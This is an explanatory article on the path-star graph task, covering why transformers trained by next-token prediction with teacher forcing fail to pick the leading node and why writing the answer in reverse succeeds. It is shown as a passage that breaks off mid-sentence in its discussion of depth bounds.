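# The path-star task: how the order of the answer changes what a transformer learns

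## What is the path-star task, and how is a model trained on it?

The path-star task is a path-finding puzzle for language models. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths run outward from a central node, and names the central node and the last node of one path. The model has to write out that path node by node, starting from the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to test the standard way of training language models. The models they trained that way did not learn it, although the puzzle is easy to do by hand. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later called it the star graph task in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) calls it the Star-Path task.

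### The graph

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge links two nodes. In a path-star graph, D paths of equal length leave one central node, the start node. Each path is called an arm and has M nodes, counting the start node. The first node after the start node is the arm's leading node. The target node is the last node of the arm that the model must write out. Since the arms share only the start node, the graph has D(M − 1) + 1 nodes and D(M − 1) edges.

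Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with D = 3 and M = 4. Its start node is 4, and its three arms are:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The graph has ten nodes and nine edges. The target node is 7, so the correct answer is "4 8 2 7" and the correct leading node is 8.

Bachmann and Nagarajan write G(d,l) for a graph with d arms, but they use l in two ways. When they first describe the task, l is the number of edges in a path. In their experiments, each path has l − 1 nodes besides the start node, so l equals M. Under this second definition, Frydenlund's example is G(3,4), and G(2,5) is a graph with two arms of five nodes each, including the start node.

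### The graph as a string of tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Here every node label is one token, and a few punctuation marks serve as separators. Leaving out the markers that open and close the sequence, one version of the example looks like this:

`5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 1 3 | 2 7 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 4 5 | / 4 7 = 4 8 2 7`

Each pair before the slash is an edge, and the node nearer the start always comes first. The pair after the slash is the query, which gives the start node, 4, and the target node, 7. Everything up to the equals sign is the prompt, and the last four tokens are the answer.

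The edges stand in random order for a good reason. Suppose the list went through the graph arm by arm:

`4 5 | 5 10 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 9 1 | 1 3 |`

In this layout, the leading node of an arm always appears six tokens before the arm's end node. A model could find the 7, copy the token six places back and get the 8 without following any edges. Shuffling the edges removes this shortcut. As Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, it also removes all other information about the graph's larger structure from the token order, so that only the edges themselves connect one node to the next.

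The labels are random for a related reason. Node 8 leads to node 2 in this graph, but in the next graph 8 may lead to 51, or may not occur at all. No label means anything outside its own prompt, and a model gains nothing from remembering which numbers tended to go together. Nor can it store the answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan draw their labels from a pool of 100. With a pool of that size, Frydenlund's formula for the number of pairings of a graph with a target,

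$$Z = \frac{|V|!}{(|V| - D(M-1) - 1)!} \times D,$$

where |V| is the size of the pool, gives about 1.9 × 10²⁰ for a graph as small as the example, and each of those has 9! = 362,880 possible orders of its edges. The original experiments trained on 200,000 samples. A test graph is therefore practically always new in its labels. Its shape is not new, because Bachmann and Nagarajan keep D, M and the pool of labels the same in training and testing. They did this deliberately: a model that fails has failed on the very kind of problem it practised, and nobody can put the failure down to a longer path or an extra arm.

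### Solving it by hand

One method starts at node 4 and tries the arms one at a time. Three edges begin with 4, and they lead to 8, 5 and 9. If the solver tries 9 first, the edge "9 1" leads to 1 and "1 3" leads to 3. No edge begins with 3, so this arm ends at the wrong node. The solver then goes back and tries 5, which leads through 10 to 6, also the wrong node. Finally, it tries 8, which leads through 2 to 7, the target. In the worst case, a solver has to explore all D arms before it can choose a leading node.

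The other method starts at the target. Only one edge has 7 in second place, "2 7", so the node before 7 is 2. In the same way, "8 2" is the only edge with 2 in second place, and "4 8" is the only one with 8 there. This reaches the start node after three steps, and reversing the nodes gives 4 8 2 7. Each step back has only one option because every node except the start node is connected to exactly one node closer to the start. Working forward from the start requires choosing among D edges, but only at node 4.

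Bachmann and Nagarajan describe both methods and regard the second as the straightforward one. But the model has to write the answer from the start node outward, so it must write 8 immediately after 4, before it has written anything that would show 8 to be right. To use the second method, it must walk back from 7 internally before it begins to write the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call problems like this, where the model must work out a later token before an earlier one, lookahead tasks.

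A model that can follow edges but ignores the target can find the three neighbours of node 4, pick one at random and trace that arm correctly to its end. It will produce the right answer one time in three. With D arms, its accuracy is 1/D, which is the chance level of the task (50 per cent with two arms, 20 per cent with five). Reaching this level requires using the prompt, since a model that ignored it and drew a label from a pool of 100 would pick the correct leading node only once in a hundred tries.

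### Next-token prediction, in training and in use

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at which comes next. Next-token prediction is training a model to make that guess well at each position from the tokens before it. For the path-star task the training signal comes from the answer tokens only, because the labels in the edge list are random and no model could predict them. Write x for the prompt, r₁, …, r_M for the nodes of the correct answer, and θ for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

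$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

For the running example it has four terms:

$$-\log p(4 \mid x) - \log p(8 \mid x, 4) - \log p(2 \mid x, 4, 8) - \log p(7 \mid x, 4, 8, 2).$$

A term is zero when the model gives the correct token probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. At probability 1/3 it is about 1.10 (in natural logarithms), and at 1/100 it is about 4.6. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to the correct tokens 4, 2 and 7, but divides its probability evenly among 8, 5 and 9 at the second step. Its total loss is about 1.10, all from the leading node. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

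The third term is the probability of 2 given the prompt and the *correct* beginning, 4 8, even if the model would have written 5 after 4 on its own. Giving the model the correct earlier answer tokens during training, instead of its own outputs, is called teacher forcing.

In use, the model receives only the prompt. It generates the answer autoregressively, producing one token at a time and adding each to its input until the answer is complete. If the model writes 5 after 4, its next input ends in "4 5", the edges lead on to 10 and 6, and the output is "4 5 10 6". That is a real arm of the graph, but the wrong one. Bachmann and Nagarajan count an answer as correct only if every node matches. Frydenlund also scores models with the true earlier tokens supplied at test time, as in training. This makes little difference to whole-answer accuracy here, since a wrong leading node makes the whole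 answer wrong under either procedure.

### Attention, the causal mask and edge lookup

Most of the models in this research are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head scores all the positions it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The next layer takes the result as input, so it can build on the information the previous layer combined.

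Models that write text from left to right also have a causal mask, a rule that lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Huang and colleagues give a compact definition of a causal attention head, in a simplified form convenient for proofs:

$$\mathrm{attn}(X; W) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MASK}(X W X^\top))\, X.$$

X has one row per token, W holds the learned parameters, and the product X W Xᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. MASK replaces the score with minus infinity wherever the second position comes later than the first. The softmax function, which converts scores into weights, then gives those positions a weight of zero.

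The mask prevents the model from looking ahead in the shuffled edge list. In the example, the edges of the target arm appear in the order "8 2", "2 7", "4 8". At "2 7", the model can look back and find that 2 follows from 8. At "8 2", it cannot find that 8 follows from 4, because "4 8" comes later, so it has to make that connection at "4 8" by looking back. Frydenlund notes that a model has to learn separate rules for these two cases. The original layout also puts the query after the graph, so the model's computations within the edge list cannot depend on which node is the target. Frydenlund's 2025 experiments put the query first for this reason.

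The basic operation is edge lookup, which means finding the edge in the prompt that contains a given node and copying the node at its other end. A node in the middle of an arm occurs in two edges, so the lookup needs a direction. Looking outward from 8 means finding the edge that begins with 8, "8 2", and copying the 2. Looking inward from 8 means finding the edge that ends with 8, "4 8", and copying the 4. Only outward lookup from the start node has more than one possible result, because three edges begin with 4.

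Transformers have a well-known mechanism that can do nearly this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. When the current token is A, and A occurred earlier with B right after it, the induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the 2 in "8 2" also carries the information "preceded by 8". When the model reaches the 8 in the answer, the second head finds the position with that information and copies the 2. A single layer is not enough, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, because B and the second A initially have no information in common for a head to match. In the path-star format, the 8 in "4 8 |" is also followed by a token, the separator, so the model has to learn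 to ignore that match. This is a small addition, and Bachmann and Nagarajan assume that a module resembling an induction head is enough for outward edge lookup.

### The question behind the task

Critics of next-token prediction had long argued that it cannot produce real planning, but Bachmann and Nagarajan thought their usual argument missed something. The argument is that a model that errs on 1 per cent of tokens has a chance of over 86 per cent of making at least one error in 200 tokens, so long answers go wrong. Defenders could appeal to the chain rule of probability. The probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so some next-token predictor exists for every task, including planning.

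Neither argument addresses whether training produces an accurate predictor. The critics assume that the trained model is nearly right at each step, then calculate how small errors accumulate. The chain rule guarantees that a good predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan built the path-star task to test whether teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place, even for problems just like those in the training data. The task is suitable because its answers can be very short. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, fewer than 4 in 100 four-token answers such as "4 8 2 7" would be wrong, so a much higher failure rate must have a cause other than the accumulation of small errors.

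Bachmann and Nagarajan's concern extends beyond graphs. A novelist who writes a surprising betrayal early in a book has usually worked out the explanation already, even if the reader doesn't learn it until chapters later. They conjecture, but do not test, that a model trained on finished novels could miss how the betrayal depends on the later explanation. In an *FAQ* on the paper, Nagarajan asks a more practical question. If current models lack some skill, and developers train a model by next-token prediction on many demonstrations of it, is the model guaranteed to learn the skill?

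## Why does ordinary training end in guessing?

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 solved examples of each path-star graph shape, and on new graphs of the same shape the models did no better than chance. Their explanation is that early in training, the model learns to fill in most of the answer with a trick that doesn't use the target. The trick can't supply the leading node, which is then too hard to learn on its own.

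### The experiment

GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that started from random parameters. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and had already been trained on a large body of ordinary text. Mamba, which also started from random parameters, is a recurrent model. It uses a running summary of the sequence, updated at each token, instead of attention. If Mamba also failed, that would suggest that the transformer architecture is not the cause.

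Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models until they got every training example right. GPT-2 Large usually needed about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. The two smaller models trained for up to 500 epochs to allow for grokking, in which a model suddenly starts solving new cases long after memorising its training data. The table gives the percentage of test answers with every node correct.

| Arms (D) | Nodes per arm (M) | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
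|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The failure in the last row is different because GPT-Mini and Mamba could not fit even the training examples, which were graphs with 20 arms, 81 nodes and 80 edges. We can therefore infer little from their zeros about what a model learns once it fits the data, so the argument depends on the other four rows.

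Other groups got the same result. Frydenlund trained a smaller transformer on two million graphs, with 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. None of the 44 runs succeeded. In *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), Hu, Ahn and colleagues found accuracy of at most 1/D on three graph shapes.

Replacing the fixed training set with new graphs does not, on its own, make models succeed in the forward order. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) keeps the original 200,000 samples and describes this as harder than generating new graphs for every batch, as some later papers do. But in Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, models still failed on graphs of only nine nodes after seeing 100 million fresh samples. Huang and colleagues varied both the size of the training set and the size of the model on the graph with two arms of five nodes, and accuracy stayed at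 50 per cent. All of these models are small by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they have not shown the failure in very large ones.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Take the running example again, with the answer "4 8 2 7" and teacher forcing.

The 4 is easy. It is in the query, always in the same place, and the model only has to copy it.

To predict the 8, the model can use the prompt and the 4. Looking up the edges from 4 gives three candidates, and the model can identify the right one only by tracing the path back from the target.

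When the model predicts the 2, it has the prompt and "4 8". It can find the 2 with a single outward lookup from the 8, without using the target.

When the model predicts the 7, it already has "4 8 2", and the edge "2 7" gives the answer in the same way. Even more easily, the model can copy the 7 from the query. Every arm in the training set has the same length, so the target is always the last node in the answer, at the same position.

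Bachmann and Nagarajan call this use of the revealed nodes the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The horse stopped tapping when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer, and it got the answers wrong when the trainer was away. In the path-star task, the correct earlier nodes are the cues.

Without the cheat, the model could learn from the later answer nodes how to walk back from the target, one step at a time. To predict the 2 from the prompt alone, it would have to find the edge that ends in 7, which is the first step of that walk. To predict the 8 from the prompt alone, it would have to take that step and then one more. But once the model uses the cheat to predict the 2 almost perfectly, the loss on the 2 is close to zero, so that prediction gives almost no signal for changing the parameters. In the example, the only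 loss left is the 1.10 at the leading node. With D arms, this loss is the natural logarithm of D.

The cheat links one part of the answer to the next, and it exists only because teacher forcing reveals the earlier part. It differs from the usual shortcuts, in which models pick up accidental patterns that link the question to the answer in the training data. Models often learn such patterns, but they typically fail when the test data differ. Looking up the next node outward from the correct node gives the right result on every path-star graph, so a larger training set does nothing to discourage the cheat.

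Frydenlund tracked the order in which a model learns the answer nodes on graphs with three arms of five nodes. Accuracy reached 100 per cent first on the start node, then on the target, which the model could place by position, and then on all the others except the leading node. Accuracy on the leading node rose for the training graphs but stayed at chance for new ones.

This explains how a model can get every training example right and still guess on the test. It memorises the leading node for each training prompt, which doesn't help with a new graph. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model handles a new graph by picking a random neighbour of the start node and following the edges outward from it.

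Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether their models relied on the cheat by supplying the start node and a random neighbour of it, then letting the model write the rest. In the running example, a model would be given "4 5" and tested on whether it continued with "10 6", down an arm that does not lead to the target. On the four graph shapes that the models could fit, they followed the supplied arm to its end in 95.9 to 100 per cent of cases. A model that copied the target into the last position would have written "4 5 10 7" and failed. By the end of training, the models therefore used edge lookup even for the last node when the two methods disagreed.

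With 20 arms, all three models scored 0.0 on this check. For GPT-2 Large, that is hard to reconcile with the 3.5 per cent in the table. A model that picks the leading node at random would be right 5 per cent of the time, so it would have to trace most arms correctly to reach 3.5 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not explain the mismatch, which is another reason to set the 20-arm graph aside.

### Why one token may not be enough

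After learning the cheat, the model still has to learn to produce 8, the leading node, from the prompt and the 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this node the indecipherable token. The model starts with no operation for inward lookup, and its training data doesn't specify one.

The argument treats learning as a search. Suppose the model can build its solution from a set C of candidate subroutines. One candidate might find a given node in the edge list and copy the token just before it, while another might copy the token three places before it. The solution is a chain of l subroutines, each feeding its output to the next, so there are |C|^l possible chains.

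With 10 candidates for each of 5 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible chains. If training showed the correct output after each step, the learner could find the right candidate for each step separately, in at most 10 trials per step and 50 in all. Doubling the number of steps to 10 would raise that maximum to 100 trials and the number of chains to 10 billion.

The supervised method works because each step gets its own training signal. When the loss depends only on the final node, a chain with four correct steps and one wrong step scores no better than a chain with none correct. Suppose the model's first lookup goes from 7 to 10 instead of 2. A correct inward lookup from 10 then gives 5, which is the wrong leading node, and the loss doesn't reflect that the second step was correct.

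Proposition 3 in Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper states this more generally. It makes two assumptions:

- The task requires composing l subroutines from C, each with a discrete output.
- The first k tokens of the answer are sensitive, meaning that a change to even one subroutine completely changes each of those tokens.

Under these conditions, learning from the first k tokens alone takes time at least on the order of |C|^l. In the path-star task, k is 1, not counting the start node, which is simply copied. Although this result is called a proposition, its authors say they justify it only informally and do not formally prove it.

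Bachmann and Nagarajan also list exceptions, and one of them fits the path-star task closely. If the model tends to use the same subroutine at every step, it only has to search |C| possibilities, which is 10 instead of 100,000. The backward walk does repeat one subroutine, since every step is an inward lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and add that repetition also allows solutions that join many edges in parallel, without a long chain of steps. They reply that the difficulty would return in a variation of the task with a different subroutine at each step. That may be true, and it would support the general argument, but it leaves open how well the proposition explains this particular failure.

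Short arms are another exception. With M = 3, the leading node is the only node between the start and the target, so a single inward lookup finds it.

On small graphs, a model could solve the task by memorisation. With 100 labels, there are too many possible edge lists to store, but a model could ignore the labels and learn, for each possible order of the edges, where in the prompt the leading node appears. This needs on the order of |E|! samples, where |E| is the number of edges. The smallest graph in the original experiments, with two arms of five nodes, has 8 edges and therefore 8! = 40,320 possible orders. The 200,000 training samples cover each order about five times on average, so the models could in principle have learned this solution, but they did not.

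The remaining exception is helpful pretraining. A model that had already seen path-finding problems with the steps written out might have learned the right algorithm. GPT-2 Large's pretraining on ordinary text was not enough to keep it from guessing.

The proposition does not fix the size of C, so we cannot use it to predict how long an arm has to be before training fails. In an arm of five nodes, only three inward lookups separate the target from the leading node. With 10 candidates for each lookup, there are 1,000 possible chains. Searching them does not seem prohibitive for a model that makes hundreds of passes through 200,000 examples. Either the set of candidates is much larger, or gradient-based training is bad at this search for another reason. In any case, such training makes small changes to millions of parameters at once rather than trying whole algorithms one by one.

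Hu and colleagues give a more formal argument, proving that once the model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, so someone who knows every bit but one can still only guess. Gradient-based training is known to be poor at learning parity, and researchers conjecture that the samples and computation required grow exponentially with the length of the string. The result makes the all-or-nothing difficulty of predicting the leading node more precise, though its strength depends partly on that conjecture.

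*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for a related task. The model has to follow one item through k reshufflings listed in the prompt, which alternate with k hidden reshufflings that are the same in every problem and that the model has to learn. A learner trained only on full-length problems needs either a number of samples or an amount of computation exponential in k. The result covers learners that work from approximate averages over the data, a standard stand-in for gradient descent.

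Wang and colleagues describe predicting the path-star leading node as essentially a problem of this kind, with the walk starting from the target. Their theorem doesn't cover the path-star task itself, because it involves hidden reshufflings that differ from step to step, while the task has no hidden part and all its steps are alike. The theorem does make the intuition behind Proposition 3 more credible. In 2025, Frydenlund still described the difficulty of learning the leading node from a single token as an open question.

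### The leading node by itself

If the explanation is right, almost all the errors should occur at the leading node, and they do. Bachmann and Nagarajan measured accuracy on that node separately, for graphs with D = 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms of five nodes, and found it close to 1/D each time. Together with the near-perfect scores on the rest of the arm, this accounts almost exactly for the overall results.

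This does not yet show how the cheat contributes to the failure. The leading node may be easy to learn on its own, but learning the cheat pushes the parameters into a state from which training cannot recover. Or the leading node may be hard to learn on its own, and the cheat lets the model predict the other nodes without learning anything from them that would help.

To find out, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to produce only the leading node, so it could not learn to predict later nodes from earlier ones in the answer. Accuracy was still close to chance, at 50.2 per cent with two arms of five nodes, 50.4 per cent with two arms of 20 nodes, 18.9 per cent with five arms, 10.4 per cent with ten and 4.5 per cent with 20. Frydenlund ran the same test with a smaller model, again 11 times for each number of arms from two to five, and again no run succeeded.

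The leading node is therefore hard even when there is no cheat to learn, so the cheat can't be the only obstacle. One of the original authors confirmed to Frydenlund that the cheat is not supposed to cause the difficulty directly. The claim is that early in training, before the model learns the cheat, all the answer nodes could still teach it the backward walk, and learning the cheat removes that possibility.

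Showing what training might have done without the cheat requires evidence from cases that remove the cheat but keep the rest of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan point to two changes that let some or most of their models succeed: hiding the earlier answer nodes during training, and writing the answer backwards.

Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a binary tree, which branches at every intermediate node, so that the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training then began to work, and its accuracy rose with more data and larger models. This fits the explanation, but besides blocking the cheat, the tree gives the model easier problems to practise on, because the later choices are shorter versions of the first one. Frydenlund later disputed how much of the failure the cheat explains.

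### How 84 per cent accuracy hides a failure

A developer who looked only at average token accuracy could easily miss all this. Take five arms of five nodes. If the model has the correct earlier nodes in front of it, it gets the start node and the last three nodes right practically every time, and the leading node right 20 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy per token is

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 20}{5} = 84 \text{ per cent},$$

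yet only 20 per cent of its answers are correct.

For D arms of M nodes each, the average token accuracy is 1 − (1 − 1/D)/M, so longer arms make the failure harder to see. With two arms of 20 nodes, 97.5 per cent of tokens are right even though half the answers are wrong. The average loss also obscures the failure. For five arms of five nodes it is about 0.32 per token, which is what a model would get by giving every correct token a probability of 72 per cent. The same average can therefore come from a model that is slightly unsure of every token or from one that is guessing only which arm to take.

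When the model has to continue from its own output, average token accuracy falls from 84 to 36 per cent. The share of entirely correct answers stays at 20 per cent, and in the rest only the start node matches.

### Why this is not an accumulation of small errors

With five arms of five nodes, the model's accuracy is 20 per cent because it gets one of the four nodes after the start wrong 80 per cent of the time. It hardly ever gets the other three wrong. The older criticism of next-token prediction was that small errors add up over a long answer, but for that to explain the 20 per cent accuracy, the model would have to get each of the four nodes wrong about a third of the time.

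Accumulating errors should also hurt long answers more than short ones. But with two arms, lengthening the path from 5 nodes to 20 barely changes accuracy. GPT-Mini drops from 49.8 to 49.1 per cent, and GPT-2 Large rises from 48.9 to 49.2.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by training GPT-Mini on graphs with various arm lengths. At test time, they gave it the correct leading node and let it generate the rest from its own output. Accuracy barely fell as the arms got longer, even with a path length of 40. Along a path of that length, the probability that the model had made no mistake so far declined exponentially, as the older criticism predicts, but errors were so rare that it remained very high to the end.

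The two kinds of failure can occur separately. A model may guess the leading node and then follow the arm perfectly, in which case no errors accumulate. Another model may have learned to plan and get each node right with a probability of 99 per cent, but it will still usually make a mistake somewhere on a long enough arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the two failures also need different remedies. A program wrapped around the second model could detect a mistake, go back and try again, but they argue that no such program could fix a model that never learned to choose the leading node.

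That goes too far for the path-star task itself. A program could give the model each neighbour of the start node in turn, let it follow the arm, and keep the arm that ends at the target. This would take at most D attempts. But then the program would do the planning, and the model would only follow edges. The number of attempts would also grow quickly in problems with more than one decision, since ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 paths to try.

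## What changes when the answer is written backwards?

In reverse order, the answer to the running example is "7 2 8 4" instead of "4 8 2 7". The prompt stays the same, and the model still learns to predict each answer token from the prompt and the correct tokens before it, but the computation needed to predict each token changes.

| Place in the answer | Forward order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
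| 1 | 4: copy from the query | 7: copy from the query |
| 2 | 8: look inward from 7 to 2, then from 2 to 8 | 2: look inward from 7 |
| 3 | 2: look outward from 8 | 8: look inward from 2 |
| 4 | 7: look outward from 2, or copy from the query | 4: look inward from 8, or copy from the query |

The model can now find each token after the 7 by looking up one edge from the previous token, as in the backward walk by hand, and it never has to choose between arms.

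When the answer is written backwards, the Clever Hans cheat with its lookup reversed is the correct algorithm. The first revealed node is now the target, so a model that only follows edges stays on the correct arm. At test time, the model can copy the target from the query without a teacher.

The training signal is also better because each lookup has its own term in the loss. This is the favourable case in Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument, in which a learner can find the right operation for each step separately.

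By the chain rule, both orders contain the same information, and a perfect model would give the correct path probability 1 in either order. The orders differ in how much the model must compute before it writes each token.

### The reversed results

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the same three models on reversed answers. The table gives the percentage of test answers with every node correct.

| Arms (D) | Nodes per arm (M) | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
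|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

On the first four graphs, all three models go from chance to almost perfect accuracy. On the graph with 20 arms, GPT-2 Large rises from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent, but GPT-Mini and Mamba get every answer wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan's description of the accuracy as near perfect "across all graphs" is therefore wrong for those two models on that graph.

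The reversed task involves no choice of arm, so the two zeros must have another cause. The models may have failed to learn edge lookup, which the reversed task still requires. This graph has at least twice as many edges as any other in the table, and its nodes use most of the available labels. GPT-Mini and Mamba also had to learn edge lookup starting from random parameters, while GPT-2 Large may have learned something similar in pretraining.

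Frydenlund repeated the comparison with a six-layer transformer on arms of five nodes, counting a run as successful if it reached at least 95 per cent whole-answer accuracy. In reverse order, all 11 runs succeeded for each number of arms from two to five. The forward order produced no successes in the same number of runs.

These results rule out several simple explanations of the forward failure. The models can learn inward lookup, even on a shuffled edge list, and 200,000 examples are enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conclude that gradient descent can learn the right-to-left solution, which in their view makes the forward failure remarkable. But the reversed models learned to take one step back for each token they wrote, while the forward order requires a model to take all the steps back before it writes the leading node. The reversed experiment does not test whether training can find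 that computation.

### Where the steps happen

A transformer applies the same fixed stack of layers for each token it writes. When the answer is written in reverse, the model makes one lookup per token and adds the result to its input, so the next lookup can start from that result. A longer arm therefore requires more tokens but no more layers per token.

Two layers are enough for a lookup, using much the same mechanism as an induction head. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that for a single layer to find the one edge that leaves a given node, the product of its number of heads, width and numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. They prove this for outward lookup, but the same argument works for finding the one edge that enters a given node.

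The causal mask causes no trouble when the answer is written backwards. Every lookup starts from a position in the answer, which comes after the entire edge list, so the order of the edges doesn't matter.

In the forward order, the model has to make M − 2 inward lookups to get from the target to the leading node. That is two lookups in the running example, three with five nodes per arm and 18 with 20. The model has to make them inside its layers, without writing any of the intermediate nodes. It can return to one lookup per token only after it has written the leading node.

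### Programs for the forward order

To find out whether a transformer can do this, Frydenlund wrote programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Programming), a small language whose operations all correspond to something a transformer can compute. Some operations change each token separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. Two others, "select" and "aggregate", together imitate attention. "Select" compares pairs of positions and marks the matches, and "aggregate" collects values from the marked positions. If a RASP program solves a task, at least one transformer can solve it too, and the length of the program gives an upper limit on the number of layers required. RASP does not allow open-ended loops, but a loop that runs once for each node in an arm is acceptable here because M is fixed.

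Three of the programs follow the arms one edge at a time. The first starts at the target and moves inward until it reaches the leading node, storing its current position in the first token of the sequence. The second moves inward from the ends of all D arms at once, then selects the arm whose end matches the target. The third moves outward from all the leading nodes. The number of layers each program needs grows in proportion to M.

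The number of layers grows with M because the edges are shuffled. If the prompt keeps each arm's edges together and in order, another of Frydenlund's programs finds the leading node by jumping back a fixed distance from the end node. This program needs the same small number of layers for any M. Frydenlund believes no program with a constant number of layers exists for shuffled edges, but has not proved it.

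A faster program for shuffled edges uses doubling. If the nodes of an arm with M = 9 are numbered by their distance from the start, the start node is 0, the leading node is 1 and the target is 8. Walking back from 8 to 1 one node at a time takes seven lookups, and each needs the result of the one before.

For doubling, give every node a pointer to the node one step closer to the start, and let the leading node point to itself. Setting up the pointers takes one lookup, which the model can do for all nodes in parallel. In each following round, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer of the node it points to:

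- At first, 8 points to 7.
- After one round, 8 points to 6, because 7 pointed to 6.
- After two rounds, 8 points to 4, because 6 had come to point to 4.
- After three rounds, 8 points to 1, because 4 had come to point to 1.

This takes four lookups in sequence instead of seven. In general, walking takes M − 2 lookups and doubling takes 1 + ⌈log₂(M − 2)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of layers therefore grows only as O(log M). But the model has to update and store the pointers of all the nodes. Frydenlund's version puts a second separator after each edge to make room for them.

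These programs all assume attention without a causal mask. Frydenlund's program for models that have one is more complicated. It places the query before the graph and starts from the leading nodes. Suppose the edges stand in the order used earlier:

`5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 1 3 | 2 7 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 4 5 |`

For the arm 4 → 9 → 1 → 3, the program begins at "4 9" and needs the edge "9 1", which comes later in the list. Information can only travel forward, so the separator after "9 1" now stores the fact that this arm's leading node is 9. The next edge, "1 3", comes before "9 1", so the program stays at "9 1" and retrieves the 3 from the earlier edge. Which rule applies at each step depends on how the edges were shuffled. The program needs O(M) layers. Frydenlund suggests that this complexity may explain why models with a causal mask find the task harder to learn.

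That explanation is less convincing for the original layout, which puts the query after the graph. The model predicts the leading node at a position after every edge, so the mask hides none of the edges from that position. There, a model could trace the path back from the target with one lookup in each layer, and would need no separate rules. The mask does hinder methods that join edges inside the edge list, including doubling.

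### How far a given number of layers can look

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had already used doubling to solve a similar problem, k-hop induction. The task is to make k hops, each of which finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. In the string "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the first hop from the final a leads to the b after the previous a. A second hop, from that b, leads to the c after the b before it.

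Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with a causal mask can do this in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Seven hops take four layers and 16 hops take six. The construction needs only one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with k. They also show that the number of layers must grow with log k unless the network is very wide. This lower bound depends on an unproved but widely accepted conjecture about how long many small machines working in parallel need to tell one large ring of nodes from two rings of half the size.

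The causal mask does no harm in the theorem's task because every hop goes backwards in the sequence. In the path-star task, the edge list is shuffled and the next edge often comes later, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly.

Sanford and colleagues also prove lower bounds for models without such parallel computation. A recurrent model, such as Mamba, needs at least k layers for k hops, unless its width grows with the length of the prompt. A one-layer transformer that writes intermediate tokens needs at least k of them, with a similar exception. However, these bounds apply to long prompts. A model with fewer layers or intermediate tokens needs a width on the order of N/k⁶, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt. With 250 tokens and three hops, that is less than 1, so the bounds do not explain why Mamba failed in the forward order.

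Ma and Sojoudi obtained a result for graphs in general. They consider depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then goes back to try another. In their version, the search looks ahead before each move. It first checks whether any unvisited neighbour of the current node can reach the target in at most L − 1 further steps, and if so, it goes there. They prove that for every k ≥ 3, some transformer with k layers can carry out this search with

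$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}.$$

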